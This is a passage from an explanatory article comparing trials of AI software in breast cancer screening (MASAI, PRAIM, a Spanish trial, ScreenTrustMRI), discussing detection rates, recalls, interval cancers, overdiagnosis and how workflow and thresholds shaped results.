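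MASAI has not yet shown how much of the gain this produced. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the software on the control group's films to find out. The radiologists may also have improved with practice, since the detection rate was 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. The radiologists knew which group each woman was in, and the trial tested one AI system on films from one region and one make of machine.

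### Germany and Spain

The German study PRAIM was larger but not randomised. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use the AI software for that examination. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes it.

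The software tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. For the most suspicious ones, it had a "safety net" alert that appeared only if a radiologist had already judged the examination to be clear, which avoided the constant marks of older CAD. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts among 260,739 women and accepted 1,077. The alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of these recalls found cancer.

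The comparison with ordinary reading depends on statistical adjustment:

| | Unadjusted: AI | Unadjusted: no AI | Adjusted: AI | Adjusted: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| PPV of recall | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

Before adjustment, the AI group had more recalls and a lower PPV. After adjustment, it had fewer recalls and a higher PPV. Some radiologists had used the AI viewer mainly for films tagged as normal and their usual software for the rest. The resulting difference in case mix should, on its own, have made recalls look rarer with AI, so the reversal probably comes from the other factor in the adjustment, the pair of radiologists who read each film. The team's simulations and several alternative analyses supported the adjusted results, but these results are weaker evidence than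 MASAI's because radiologists could choose when to use the software.

PRAIM also shows that thresholds can carry over from old data to new patients. Vara set the thresholds on separate data representative of German screening, aiming to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In the study, the figures were 56.7% and 1.5%.

A Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 went further and let software clear low-risk examinations without a human reader. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, according to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer. The cancer detection rate rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, and the trial could not show that this increase stayed within its preset limit. Because cancers and recalls rose by almost the same percentage, the PPV did not change, as AuntMinnie's *Mammography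 AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* confirms. Both rates rose with ordinary digital mammography but stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

Other studies have found smaller effects. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screening examinations and found essentially no change in cancers detected (ratio 1.01) or recalls (ratio 1.00). However, some of these studies used old films, so they could not count all the extra cancers that a prospective study would find by following up women whom only the AI flagged.

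### Cancers that surface between screenings

Screening trials cannot biopsy every woman with a negative mammogram, so they usually rely on interval cancers instead. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, for example a year later, and the screening may have missed them. They also matter because they tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening, as *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes.

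Kelly and colleagues' data show how much the choice of follow-up affects the reported sensitivity. The software, films and threshold are the same in each line of this table, which combines their figures for the three kinds of cancer:

| Cancers counted | Total | Flagged by AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 876 | about 800 | 91% |
| Also those that surfaced before the next screening | 1,212 | about 884 | 73% |
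| Also those found at the next screening, three years later | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54% |

The first line gives the highest figure because it includes only cancers that radiologists had already found. The figure in the last line may be too low, because some of the later tumours were probably too small to see at the original screening or did not exist yet.

Reviewing the earlier mammograms can help separate these cases. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, studied the previous mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. Two radiologists classified each as showing nothing, minimal signs or a cancer that the reader should have caught. An AI system gave the top risk score to a third of the mammograms and marked the right place on 83 of them. The team calculated that AI could prevent 19.3% of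 interval cancers if about 10% of women were recalled, 11.2% if 4% were recalled, and 4.7% if 1% were recalled.

In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, close to that prediction, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the permitted 20%, but it did not establish a reduction. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, a press release republished by ecancer, nevertheless says that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

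Counting interval cancers also leaves out slow-growing tumours. If radiologists miss a tumour that causes no symptoms before the next screening, the trial counts the original negative result as correct. Screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), and these count as successes in both the detection rate and the sensitivity.

MASAI's figures suggest that the issue is substantial. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, for a total of 420 compared with 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of tumours, so apart from chance, the 65 additional cancers must be ones that would have come to light later or not at all. If none of the 76 extra cancers found at screening would ever have caused harm, the AI group's sensitivity for the remaining cancers would be 262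 out of 344, or 76%, only slightly above the control group's 73.8%.

That is an extreme assumption. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and AI-supported screening found no more of the lowest-grade ductal in situ cancers, the ones most likely to be harmless. In PRAIM, by contrast, in situ cancers made up about 60% of the increase of one cancer per 1,000 women. Longer follow-up can help separate the two explanations, because the control group's total should catch up in later screening rounds if the AI only found cancers earlier. Lång's team plans to study the next round, and PRAIM has yet to report interval cancers.

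A second test can check some of the negatives sooner. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, women could take part if their mammogram was negative but their AI score was in the top 6.9%, and the researchers randomly chose some of them for an MRI scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that MRI found about 64 cancers per 1,000 scans in these women. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reported that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower in women who had the scan. The trial does not measure how many cancers remain among women with lower scores, because they were not eligible.

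### Why the two generations fared differently

Both generations of software were used in screening services where fewer than 1% of women had cancer, so low prevalence cannot explain why one disappointed and the other did well. It did make false alarms a bigger problem for both than they had appeared to be in enriched tests.

Better software is part of the explanation, but how large a part is uncertain because these studies did not run old and new systems on the same films. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of one modern product on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% before. A test set of cancers that radiologists had found would have shown a clear improvement, although the software had not become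 better at spotting those they missed.

Workflow probably mattered as much. Older CAD marked films for American radiologists, who usually worked alone and already recalled about one healthy woman in ten. In MASAI, a second radiologist read the films that the software rated riskiest, and radiologists could discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting before recalling anyone. In PRAIM, the safety-net alert appeared only when the software rated a film highly suspicious and the radiologist disagreed. The 2008 trial suggests that even the old software could be useful in a service designed for two readers, and the Spanish trial shows that modern software can still increase recalls.

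The choice of threshold also matters. The software at the London services ranked films well but flagged more than a tenth of women, because nobody had yet adjusted it to the services' current images. If radiologists had acted on those flags, the result might have resembled Fenton's.

The retrospective studies were most reliable on narrow questions. Lång's review of interval cancers came close to MASAI's result, and Vara's earlier data gave thresholds that worked in PRAIM. The studies were much less informative about how radiologists would use the software's advice. This gap made CAD look better than it was and may have made deep learning look worse. Factors other than enrichment also caused error. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reported a pooled AUROC of 0.89, with a plausible range of 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. Differences in study design did not explain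 the spread.

According to the same review, only one randomised trial has shown higher cancer detection, and it tested one system in one country. England began a larger trial in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Women in England are screened every three years, compared with every 18 months to two years in Sweden, so missed cancers will have more time to surface between rounds.
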